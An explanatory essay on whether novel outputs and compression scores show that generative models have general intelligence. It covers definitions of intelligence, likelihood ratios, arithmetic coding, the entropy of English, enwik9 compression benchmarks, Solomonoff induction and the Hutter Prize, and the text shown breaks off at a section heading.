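# Do novel outputs and compression scores show that generative models have general intelligence?

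## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence for it?

A generative model is a computer program that learns from many examples and then produces new items of the same kind. Large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, produce text and computer code; other generative models produce pictures, sound or video. Much of this output, including essays, programs and proofs, appears to be new. Language models also predict text so well that engineers can use their predictions to compress it further than dedicated compression programs can. Some researchers take one or both of these facts as evidence of general intelligence, the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Others say neither fact can show it.

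The disagreement has practical consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement in October 2025 so that a panel of experts must verify any announcement by OpenAI that it has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). The panel will need to decide what counts as evidence.

### How a language model learns

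A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Before training, it gives "Paris" and "spoon" about the same probability of following "The capital of France is". The training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually comes next, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make that token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Training reduces the log loss, the average number of bits needed to encode each token using the model's probabilities, which is why prediction and compression come up together in this debate.

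When generating text, the model runs as it does in training, but with no original text to check its predictions against. Software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Training produces a base model, which developers usually post-train with examples or rewards to turn it into an assistant or a problem solver.

The code people write for a generative model is fairly short. It specifies how the parameters combine and how training adjusts them, and it contains no rules about grammar, arithmetic or geography. The finished model's abilities depend on billions of parameters that nobody chose individually. A programmer can print them all and still not know whether the model can plan a journey. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, describes a way of scoring a program by inspecting its implementation, but he considers it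 most relevant where someone can list or describe every possible input, as in the game Connect Four. Nobody can do that for open conversation. Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist, says of such systems, "We do not understand why we were successful", in an article by Johnson for the University of California. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis to which over 100 experts contributed, write that the way models acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*).

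So the makers, like everyone else, mostly have to infer a model's abilities from its outputs and its scores.

### Two inferences and how strongly to hold them

One inference is that the model produces new and plausible things, so it is generally intelligent. The other is that the model compresses data very well, so it is generally intelligent. People who endorse either inference can have quite different views of how its premise supports its conclusion.

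- On the strong claim, the fact is proof. No system without general intelligence could do this.
- On the moderate claim, the fact is evidence. It makes general intelligence more probable than it was before, perhaps by a lot and perhaps by very little.
- On the weak claim, the fact is a useful measure of progress. A better score marks a more capable model, whether or not any model has crossed a line that deserves the name.

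A single counterexample is enough to refute the strong claim, and philosophers have had one for decades. Tim Maudlin restates it in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, arguing that a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could pass any test conducted through a keyboard, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Such a table would not fit in the visible universe, but Maudlin answers that this doesn't matter because he is arguing about what outputs can prove in principle, and he is right about that. The example is much weaker against the moderate claim, because a system that nobody could build does not help an observer judge the systems that people have built. Maudlin adds that language models themselves show how compact an unintelligent system with good outputs can be, but this assumes that language models are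 unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature*, is the best-known recent argument from behaviour. The argument is of the moderate kind, though it concludes that AI already has human-level intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues write that people judge each other's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. Daily Nous quotes them as saying that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates". According to Johnson, they sort this evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next requires achievements such as gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They hold that leading models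 already meet the lower two, and that few humans meet the highest.

Some of the criticism they met is about terminology. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical blog post, objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same. Daniel Story makes a related complaint at Daily Nous: they start from a human standard, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. Whether the evidence is sufficient depends on which of several definitions is used.

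### What "general intelligence" might mean

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and looked for what they had in common. Many described an individual who interacts with an environment, pursues a goal in it, and has to cope with situations that could not have been foreseen. Legg and Hutter summarized these features by saying that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition does not depend on how the agent achieves its goals. They treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, and allow that other capacities, including some that humans lack, might have the same effect. The agent must be able to use its knowledge for some purpose, not just store it as a library does.

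On this view, evidence of general intelligence is a record of success across many different environments. A good poem is a success in only one. A good compression score shows success at prediction, which may help an agent reach many goals, but the score doesn't show that the agent reaches them. A full test isn't feasible, because the formal version of the definition covers every environment that a computer could simulate. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from it "is not straightforward".

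Chollet thinks that even a long record of success can mislead, because developers can produce skill by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. To measure it, a tester has to know what the system started with, how much relevant practice it has had, and how much the new tasks differ from both. He also rejects a single absolute scale for all possible minds, which Legg and Hutter rely on, and argues that human tasks are the only range of tasks researchers can meaningfully assess at present.

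Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of small puzzles. The test-taker sees a few pairs of input and correct output grids, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require counting, symmetry and the notion of an object, but no specialist knowledge. In 2024 Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that a high score alone would not settle the question, since a developer might have trained the model on millions of similar puzzles. He said he would change his mind if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapts on the spot to a task that is new relative to its training data. By 2025 he saw movement in that direction. The Decoder reported his observation that a specialised version of OpenAI's o3 model matched human performance on the original ARC,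 which he attributed to methods that let a system adapt while it works on a problem.

Under Chollet's definition, a model's history matters as much as its output when judging whether a novel output shows intelligence. A proof is strong evidence if the training data contained nothing like it, but weak evidence if the data contained a thousand near-copies.

Some writers doubt that intelligence is mainly a matter of learning efficiently. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency, though it grants that learning quickly is one manifestation of intelligence. Chen and colleagues, in a passage that Elisa Freschi quotes at Daily Nous, point out that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays just as well as one who took one year. Freschi replies that the gap between an infant and a language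 model is much larger, because the infant learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the language that the model needs. To her, this suggests a different process. The chess example shows that two players can be equally good at chess, but it doesn't show which of them would learn an unfamiliar game faster, which is what Chollet wants to measure.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They weight ten abilities equally, drawing on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from about a century of data on how people's test results cluster. They graded two OpenAI models, both since superseded.

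| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Neither inference has much support under this definition. The list of abilities does not include compression. Producing new and plausible things earns points mainly for writing (3 points), the fluent production of ideas and words (6) and the generation of images and video (3), a total of 12 out of 100. GPT-4 received full marks for writing and 4 of the 6 points for fluency, but none for on-the-spot reasoning, which is tested with new problems that habit cannot solve. If the grading is sound, a model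 can produce plausible text fluently without that ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of an "illusion of generality", which arises when a strength hides a weakness. Their main example is feeding a model very long inputs because it cannot retain anything from one session to the next.

The equal weights are easy to criticize. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new deserves credit towards general intelligence for being fast. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this. They write that a system with a 90% total but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, interprets the standard as parity across the entire profile, which neither graded model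 reached. It also finds the definition ambiguous about whether performance in response to a prompt is enough.

### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, start from something close to Legg and Hutter's phrase but deny that it yields a ranking. Goals and environments come in an enormous number of types. Combining performance on all of them into one number requires deciding how to divide them up and how much weight to give each, and no division or weighting is the correct one. One choice might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible choice gives a very different figure. On their account, general intelligence is real, but it comes in degrees along a great many dimensions.

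People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so psychologists use a single number to summarize a person's intelligence, with some success. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that this correlation holds, at best, within one species. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but this doesn't show that they match people at everything else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because they expect it to combine superhuman results with errors that hardly any person would make.

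A single impressive success or absurd failure is poor evidence of how broad a model's abilities are. Humans, for example, fall for optical illusions, but nobody counts this against their general intelligence.

The argument's strength depends on how closely abilities in AI systems correlate with one another. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, who found that many capabilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computation used in training. This gives some support to the weak claim, since a single score could then rank models against one another. It does not show how a model's abilities correspond to a person's.

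### Putting a number on the evidence

The moderate claim doesn't specify how much an output or a score should change anyone's mind. The standard way to measure this is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The hypothesis must be either true or false, so anyone who thinks general intelligence comes in degrees must first choose a threshold, such as competent work on a stated list of unfamiliar tasks.

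In an invented example, an observer thinks, before seeing any output, that there is a 20% chance that a certain model has general intelligence, or odds of 1 to 4. The model then produces a new and plausible short story. The observer thinks a model with general intelligence would do this with probability 0.9, and a model without it with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives new odds of 1.5 to 4, which is a probability of 1.5 divided by 5.5, or about 27%. The table varies only the probability that a model without general intelligence would produce such a story.

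| Probability of the output with general intelligence | Probability without it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of general intelligence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | about 27% |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 30 | about 88% |
| 0.9 | 0 | unlimited | 100% |

The bottom row is the strong claim. In the top row the output is no evidence at all.

The dispute is largely about that second figure, the probability that a system without general intelligence would produce the same output. Hardly anyone doubts that a generally intelligent system could write a plausible story. Maudlin gives the example of a shopper who can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but can't rely on a glance after learning that many people have spent a long time making imitation apples. Engineers built language models to produce human-like text, so such text is weaker evidence of general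 intelligence when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person. Chollet argues that because nobody is born knowing chess, a person who plays it well must be good at learning, but a chess program need not be. The probability of playing well without general intelligence is therefore tiny for a person and close to 1 for a program.

This partly answers Chen and colleagues' charge that people who demand more of machines are biased, because identical behaviour can be stronger or weaker evidence depending on what an observer knows about its origin. Chen and colleagues have a stronger argument from breadth. A special-purpose explanation fully accounts for what a chess program does, but it accounts for much less of what a system does when that system also writes software and solves olympiad problems.

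Breadth also affects the arithmetic. Four independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the observer's probability from 20% to about 56%. If one explanation, such as close copies in the training data, accounts for all four, the last three add almost nothing.

The same calculation applies to compression. Ordinary file-compression programs shrink text considerably, and nobody credits them with general intelligence, so the second figure is close to 1 for any score they can reach. Any evidence must come from the additional bits that a language model saves, and from what a system must have learned to save them.

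## How does predicting text amount to compressing it?

If a predictor can guess parts of a text correctly, those parts can be left out of the file, because an identical predictor can fill them back in. Claude Shannon demonstrated this in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) with a guessing game. A person guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time and was told the right character after each mistake. In a passage of 129 letters and spaces, the person guessed 89 correctly. Shannon replaced each correctly guessed character with a dash, leaving only 40 of the original characters. He then imagined an "identical twin" of the guesser, who would make exactly the same guesses. The twin could recover the original from the reduced version by guessing each character in turn, keeping the guess wherever there was a dash and otherwise using the character shown.

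A second copy of a language model can serve as the kind of twin that no person has, because it produces the same probabilities when given the same text and run in the same way.

### From probabilities to bits

Shannon's dashes record only whether the best guess was right. A language model assigns a probability to every possible token, and arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, uses all of these probabilities. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into sections, one for each possible next token. Each section is as wide as that token's probability. The encoder keeps the section of the token that actually comes next, divides it in the same way using the model's new probabilities, and continues to the end of the text. It then writes, in binary, a number inside the final interval.

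Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8 to the four tokens of a text. The positions of the sections below are arbitrary, but the encoder and decoder must use the same ones.

| Token | Probability | Interval after this token | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 |
| Second | 1/4 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 2 |
| Third | 1/2 | 0.3125 to 0.375 | 1 |
| Fourth | 1/8 | 0.3125 to 0.3203125 | 3 |

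The final interval is 1/128 wide, the product of the four probabilities. Each binary digit halves the range in which a number can lie, so seven digits are enough to pick out an interval of that width (2⁷ = 128). Here the digits are 0101000. The decoder runs the same model, finds that the number lies in the first token's section, narrows the range to that section, and recovers the other tokens in the same way.

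A token with probability p therefore takes log₂(1/p) bits, the number of halvings needed to shrink an interval to a fraction p of its width. Multiplying the probabilities corresponds to adding the bit counts, so the whole text takes 1 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 7 bits. A token can take a fractional number of bits because the encoder turns the entire text into a single number. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.15 bits, and one with probability 1/1,000 adds about 10. A token with probability zero can't be encoded, because its section has no width.

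Most probabilities are not exact powers of one half, so the ideal length is usually not a whole number of bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) gives the length of the encoded message as the ideal length, rounded up, plus one bit. The encoded message is therefore less than two bits longer than the ideal, however long the message is.

The log loss, which training reduces, is the average of these code lengths over the tokens in a text. Its expected value over all the texts a source might produce is the cross-entropy. Delétang and colleagues point out that training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text, whether or not its developers want to compress anything. They can find out how well it would compress text without running an encoder, because the compression rate follows directly from the model's loss (*Benchmarking Language Modeling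 for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, 2026).

### Perplexity and bits per character

The seven bits in the example can produce three scores. Dividing by the four tokens gives a log loss of 1.75 bits per token. Raising two to that power gives a perplexity of about 3.36, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 3.36 equally likely tokens. If the four tokens span 14 characters, dividing by characters gives 0.5 bits per character.

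Now suppose another model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits the same 14 characters into seven tokens. If this model also needs seven bits in total, its log loss is 1 bit per token and its perplexity is 2. That perplexity looks much better than the first model's, but the two models compress the text equally well. Perplexities are comparable only between models that divide the text the same way. Bits per character avoids this problem because the number of characters doesn't depend on the model.

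Token length depends on both the text and the tokenizer. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured it for four models on nine collections of text. With the tokenizer of OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, tokens averaged 4.79 characters in web text and 3.93 in poetry. With the tokenizer of a model they had trained, tokens averaged 3.59 characters in the same poetry.

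Some researchers report bits per byte, which is nearly the same as bits per character for plain English text. Many also report loss in nats, which use the natural logarithm instead of base 2. Dividing nats per token by 0.693, and then by the average number of characters per token, gives bits per character.

Even with a fair unit of measurement, the choice of tokenizer affects how well a model compresses text. In theory it shouldn't, because cutting text into tokens loses nothing. Delétang and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia text with different tokenizers. Their model with 38 million parameters compressed a larger Wikipedia file to 6.4% of its size when it read single characters, and to 9.0% when it used a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. A model with 200,000 parameters did better with the 20,000-token vocabulary, compressing the file to 19.3% of its size, compared with 22.9% for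 single characters.

### From compressor to predictor

Conversely, every lossless compression method implicitly defines a probability model, according to *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026). There are a limited number of short bit strings, so no method can shorten every file. A designer who gives some files short codes has to give others longer ones, and in effect treats the files with short codes as more likely.

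One can get a prediction from an ordinary compressor such as gzip by appending each possible next character to the text in turn and compressing the result. Suppose a text compresses to 800 bits, adding an "e" brings it to 802, and adding a "q" brings it to 809. The two extra bits for "e" correspond to a probability of 1/4, and the nine for "q" to 1/512. After scaling these probabilities to add up to 1, software can generate text from them as it does from a language model's probabilities, which makes the compressor a generative model.

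Delétang and colleagues did this with gzip and with DeepMind's Chinchilla family of language models. They supplied 1,948 bytes of a Wikipedia passage about the House of Lords and generated the next 100 bytes. The gzip continuations were strings of letters and punctuation with hardly any recognisable words. The largest Chinchilla model continued with grammatical sentences about the titles of life peers.

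They add that a good compression rate doesn't guarantee good samples, because small errors accumulate when a model continues from its own output. The procedure also puts gzip at a disadvantage, because gzip saves space by recognising repeated strings, and testing one character at a time can miss a string that would have compressed well. In practice, though, models with lower loss have often generated better text.

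A base model's fluent output and its compression score both come from the same next-token probabilities. Someone who knows that a model has an excellent score should already expect fairly plausible text, so seeing the text adds less evidence about general intelligence than it would if the two were independent.

### How low can the loss go?

Even a perfect predictor could not predict everything people write, just as it could not predict every toss of a coin that lands heads three times out of four. A model that assigns heads a probability of 1/2 needs 1 bit to encode each toss. A model that assigns the correct 3/4 needs about 0.81 bits per toss on average, and no model can do better in the long run. This minimum is the entropy of the source, and any bits above it come from assigning the wrong probabilities.

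Nobody knows the minimum for English. Shannon estimated it by taking more and more context into account. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would take 4.7 bits. Knowing how common each letter is reduces this to 4.14, also knowing the previous letter reduces it to 3.56, and knowing the previous two reduces it to about 3.3. He had no frequency tables for sequences of more than three letters, so he used the guessing game for longer contexts. Given the preceding 100 characters, his subject guessed the next one on the first try 80 times out of 100. Shannon concluded that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter, though the range behind this figure was wide. According to Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, his bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, and in 1978 Cover and King obtained an upper bound of 1.25 by having people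 bet on the next letter.

Language models have replaced the human guessers. The average number of bits per character a model needs to encode text it has not memorised is an upper bound on the entropy, because wrong probabilities can only add bits. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) found that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B needed an average of 2.56 nats per token to encode 925 Reddit stories. At three to four characters per token, that is between 0.92 and 1.23 bits per character, close to Shannon's estimate.

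But Shannon's figure depends on how much preceding text the predictor can use. Shannon thought his results were levelling off at about 100 characters of context. Scheibner and colleagues extended the context to about 10,000 characters and found that the number of bits needed per character of web text was still falling slowly. Poetry needed more bits per character, and its figure did seem to level off. The researchers are unsure whether differences between genres come from the texts themselves or from the models' training data.

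Scheibner and colleagues compared how uncertain each model was, according to its own probabilities, with the number of bits it actually needed. The two agreed closely for three of the four models at long context. A perfect model would show this agreement, but a poor one could too, so it doesn't establish that a model has reached the minimum number of bits. For example, a weather forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is exactly as uncertain as the results warrant, but another forecaster with a barometer could still do much better.

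In *Know Your Limits*, Badger and Neligeorge (2025) consider accurate entropy estimates from ordinary language models to require too much computation at present, and try a different design. One part of their model reads a whole passage, including the words still to be predicted, and passes a short summary to the part that predicts. They add the size of the summary to the total, so that any information it gives away is counted. They hope this design will get close to the entropy with less training. On full-length passages, after about 33 billion tokens of training, its prediction loss was 2.297 nats per token, against 2.549 for an ordinary model. At eight bits for each number in the summary, the summary adds 0.347, which brings the total to 2.644, still worse than the ordinary model. Badger and Neligeorge project that their design will overtake the ordinary one at about 46 billion tokens.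 These models are small, with at most 250 million parameters, and the experiment doesn't establish the entropy of English.

Even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero, because writers make choices that the preceding text doesn't determine. We don't know what that minimum loss is, so we can't convert a score of 0.6 bits per character into a percentage of the way to perfect prediction.

### Compressing text, pictures and speech

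Delétang and colleagues made the best-known measurements in 2023, with models that are now several generations old. They used three files of one gigabyte each. The text file, enwik9, is the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. The image file contains small greyscale patches cut from photographs, and the audio file contains short pieces of recorded speech. The table shows compressed size as a percentage of original size, so lower is better.

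| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Image patches | Speech | Wikipedia text, parameters included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (used in 7-Zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

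The small Transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) had trained only on the first tenth of the Wikipedia file. It compressed Wikipedia text better than every conventional program but more than doubled the size of the images. Assigning the same probability to all 256 levels of brightness would take 8 bits per pixel. The small model needed about 17 because it gave high probabilities to things that occur in Wikipedia articles and very low ones to the pixels that came next. An excellent compression score on one kind of data therefore doesn't show that a model can compress another kind.

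Chinchilla's results on images and speech are more interesting as evidence of breadth. It had trained on text, and Delétang and colleagues think it unlikely that much image or audio data was hidden in that text. Close copies in the training data therefore probably can't explain these results, though they could explain part of the score on Wikipedia, which was among Chinchilla's training texts. Chinchilla also had to compress each piece of 2,048 bytes separately, while the conventional programs in the table worked on the whole file. Delétang and colleagues attribute its success to in-context learning, in which a model adapts to the material in front of it without any change to its parameters. But a system can save many bits on a photograph just by learning that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. LZMA2, an ordinary compression program, reached 57.9% on the same patches. The patches were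 also greyscale and flattened into single rows, and the speech had only 8 bits per sample, so PNG and FLAC were not compressing the full-colour pictures and high-quality recordings that people normally use them for.

In their abstract, Delétang and colleagues report better figures for the same model, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. They don't explain the difference, but it is exactly 4.6 percentage points in both cases, which suggests that only one set of figures includes a fixed amount of extra data for each byte. To feed images and sound to a text model, they did drop one bit from every byte and store it separately. Stored in full, though, those bits would add 12.5 points, so they can't be the whole explanation. Chinchilla beats the conventional programs on either set of figures.

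### Counting the model itself

The last column of the table raises the question of what to include in the total. A decoder can't recover the text without the model, and the largest Chinchilla model takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, 140 times the size of the file it was compressing. Researchers handle the model's size in three ways, each suited to a different question.

| Included in the total | Question it answers | Result on enwik9 |
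|---|---|---|
| Coded text only | How well does this trained model predict this text? | Chinchilla 70B: 8.3% |
| Coded text and parameters (two-part code) | Do the model and the coded text together describe the data more briefly than the data itself? | Chinchilla 70B: 14,008.3% |
| Coded text and training program, learning from scratch (prequential code) | How quickly does this method learn to predict this text? | NNCP: 10.7% |

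Leaving the parameters out of the compressed size is reasonable when comparing trained models. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) defends this by arguing that a model can be reused, so its size becomes negligible once it has compressed enough text. But a model could then score well by storing a copy of the file rather than by knowing English. For example, a program that contained all of enwik9 could compress enwik9 to almost nothing.

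A two-part code removes that loophole because it counts a stored copy in full. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) describes the total as the complexity of the model plus the length of the coded data. The smallest total any program could achieve is the Kolmogorov complexity of the data, which no algorithm can compute in general. Larger models can achieve a smaller total only on larger collections of data. If Chinchilla kept compressing text to 8.3% of its original size, it would need about 150 gigabytes of text before the total was smaller than the uncompressed text, and about 950 gigabytes to beat LZMA2. Delétang and colleagues found the same trade-off with small models. Each file had a best model size, beyond which the extra parameters took up more space than they saved.

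The two-part total penalizes neural networks heavily because it includes every parameter at nearly full length, even if many of them contribute little. A prequential code avoids sending the parameters. The sender and the receiver start with the same short program and the same untrained model. The sender encodes the first piece of text using the untrained model's probabilities, which are poor, so this piece takes many bits. The receiver decodes it. Both then train their models on that piece in the same way, which keeps the models identical, and they repeat the process with the next piece. By the end, the receiver has rebuilt the trained model from the decoded text.

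The total then depends on how fast the model learns. Suppose two models each need 4 bits per character at first and then drop to 1 bit, one after a million characters and the other after 100 million. On a file of a billion characters, the fast learner needs 1,003 million bits and the slow one 1,300 million, even though both have the same log loss once trained. Of the three totals, this one comes closest to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficiency in learning, though it measures only prediction, and only on one stream of data. Scoring Chinchilla this way would require putting its whole training set at the start of the stream.

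The computer scientist Matt Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs on enwik9 by the size of the compressed file plus the program needed to decompress it. In the March 2026 update, the leader was NNCP, a Transformer that learns while it compresses. Its total was 107,261,318 bytes, or 10.7% of the original, including less than one megabyte for the decompression program. NNCP took nearly three days to compress the file, while gzip took under two minutes.

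NNCP starts with no knowledge of English, yet its score is within 2.4 percentage points of that of Chinchilla, which had trained on a huge amount of text. Part of the reason is that NNCP can learn from everything earlier in the file, while Chinchilla had to start afresh every 2,048 bytes. Nobody would expect NNCP to answer questions about chemistry or write a working program after reading a gigabyte of Wikipedia. If it can't, then a system without general intelligence can score about 10% on this file, and that score alone is weak evidence that any other system has general intelligence.

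## Why might good compression be a sign of intelligence?

The theoretical case for compression starts from a predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference* (1964). Nobody can build this predictor, but given enough data, it would do almost as well as the best program anyone could write to predict that data, without knowing in advance which program that is. It depends on the idea of a shortest description.

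### The shortest description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, in which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter answers questions about the Hutter Prize, which he funds, gives the example of a thousand digits that begin 14159 and end 01989. Someone who doesn't recognise them can neither compress them nor predict the next digit. They are the first thousand decimals of π, so a program of a few lines can print them, and the same program can go on to the next digit. In this case, finding a short description also means learning to predict the digits.

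The length of the shortest program that outputs a string depends on the programming language. But a program written in one language will run in another if an interpreter comes with it, so changing the language changes the string's complexity by at most the length of an interpreter.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a second program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is above a million bits. If the two programs together took up 100,000 bits, they would form a 100,000-bit program for a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. Any program that prints a string does still give an upper limit on the string's complexity. Hutter points out that someone who found the shortest program for enwik9, the billion-byte Wikipedia file, would never know that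 they had.

### Solomonoff's mixture

Solomonoff's predictor combines the predictions of every possible program. A program L bits long gets a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves its weight. (The programming language must be one in which no complete program is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.) The probability that the mixture M assigns to a text x is the weighted sum of the probabilities P that the programs assign to it:

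M(x) = Σ 2^(−L) × P(x)

Suppose we consider only two programs in a language, a one-bit program that treats a coin as fair and a three-bit program that always predicts heads. Their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. The fair-coin program assigns ten heads in a row a probability of 1/1,024, and the always-heads program assigns them a probability of 1. The weighted sum is 1/2,048 + 1/8, or about 0.1255. The mixture therefore needs just under 3 bits to encode the ten heads, compared with 10 bits for the fair-coin program and 0 bits for the always-heads program. After those ten heads, the mixture gives an eleventh head a probability of 99.8%.

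The general result follows in two steps. No term in the sum is negative, so M(x) is at least as large as any single term, 2^(−L) × P(x). Taking logarithms turns these probabilities into code lengths:

log₂(1/M(x)) ≤ log₂(1/P(x)) + L

The mixture uses at most L more bits than a predictor whose program is L bits long, however long the text is. In the coin example, L was 3. For a predictor with a million-bit program, the mixture uses at most 0.001 extra bits per character on a text of a billion characters, and this limit shrinks as the text gets longer.

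### From predicting to acting

Legg and Hutter used the same kind of weights in their formal measure of intelligence:

Υ(agent) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(agent, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. Each environment responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that simulates it. Simpler environments get more weight, so one whose shortest program is 10 bits long counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20 bits. Legg and Hutter see this weighting as a form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. It also keeps the sum finite.

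K describes the environment in this formula, and the agent isn't scored on compression. The connection to compression comes from the agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter calls AIXI. AIXI isn't told which environment it is in. It considers every program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, giving shorter programs more weight, as in Solomonoff's mixture. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action up to some point in the future, takes the first step of the best one, and recalculates after the next observation. Hutter argues that compressing well means predicting well, and that an agent needs to predict its environment well to act well.

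### Mahoney's test and the Hutter Prize

Matt Mahoney proposed a practical version of this idea for text in 1999. His *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* compared answering the question "What are roses?" with predicting the next word after "Roses are". Both seem to require the same knowledge of the world. Similarly, a program that knew the probability of every possible conversation could calculate how likely each reply to a question was, by dividing the probability of the question followed by that reply by the probability of the question alone. It could then choose its replies accordingly. An ideal text compressor has to know these probabilities, so Mahoney argues in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* that ideal compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in a typed conversation.

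Hutter set up his prize in 2006 to encourage work on this problem. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* calls intelligence "a slippery concept" and file sizes "hard numbers". Since 2020 contestants have had to compress enwik9 without losing any characters, and the decompression program counts towards the total size. Each 1% improvement on the record earns €5,000. The programs can use only one processor core and less than 10 gigabytes of memory, can't use graphics chips, and must finish within roughly 50 to 100 hours, depending on the machine. In July 2026 Vladimir Ivanov won €37,300 for reducing the total by about 7.5%, to 100,424,672 bytes, which was still the record in October.

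The winning programs have mostly belonged to a family that began with Mahoney's PAQ. These programs run many small predictors side by side, each using a different aspect of the preceding text, and adjust the weight given to each one as they go. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll's *fx2-cmix*, which won in 2024, also reordered the Wikipedia articles and transformed the text with a dictionary before compressing it. David Freelan's *cmix-obias*, which won in July 2026, added a small neural network that he had trained beforehand, whose parameters take up 23,002 bytes.

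Mahoney's own benchmark uses the same file but has looser hardware limits. NNCP led in March 2026 but has since lost first place. Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* lists cmix-neif 2.0 at 89.35 megabytes in November. The best entry with a neural network as its only predictor ranked 13th, and all twelve programs above it combined a Transformer with hand-designed models.

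### Sutskever's argument

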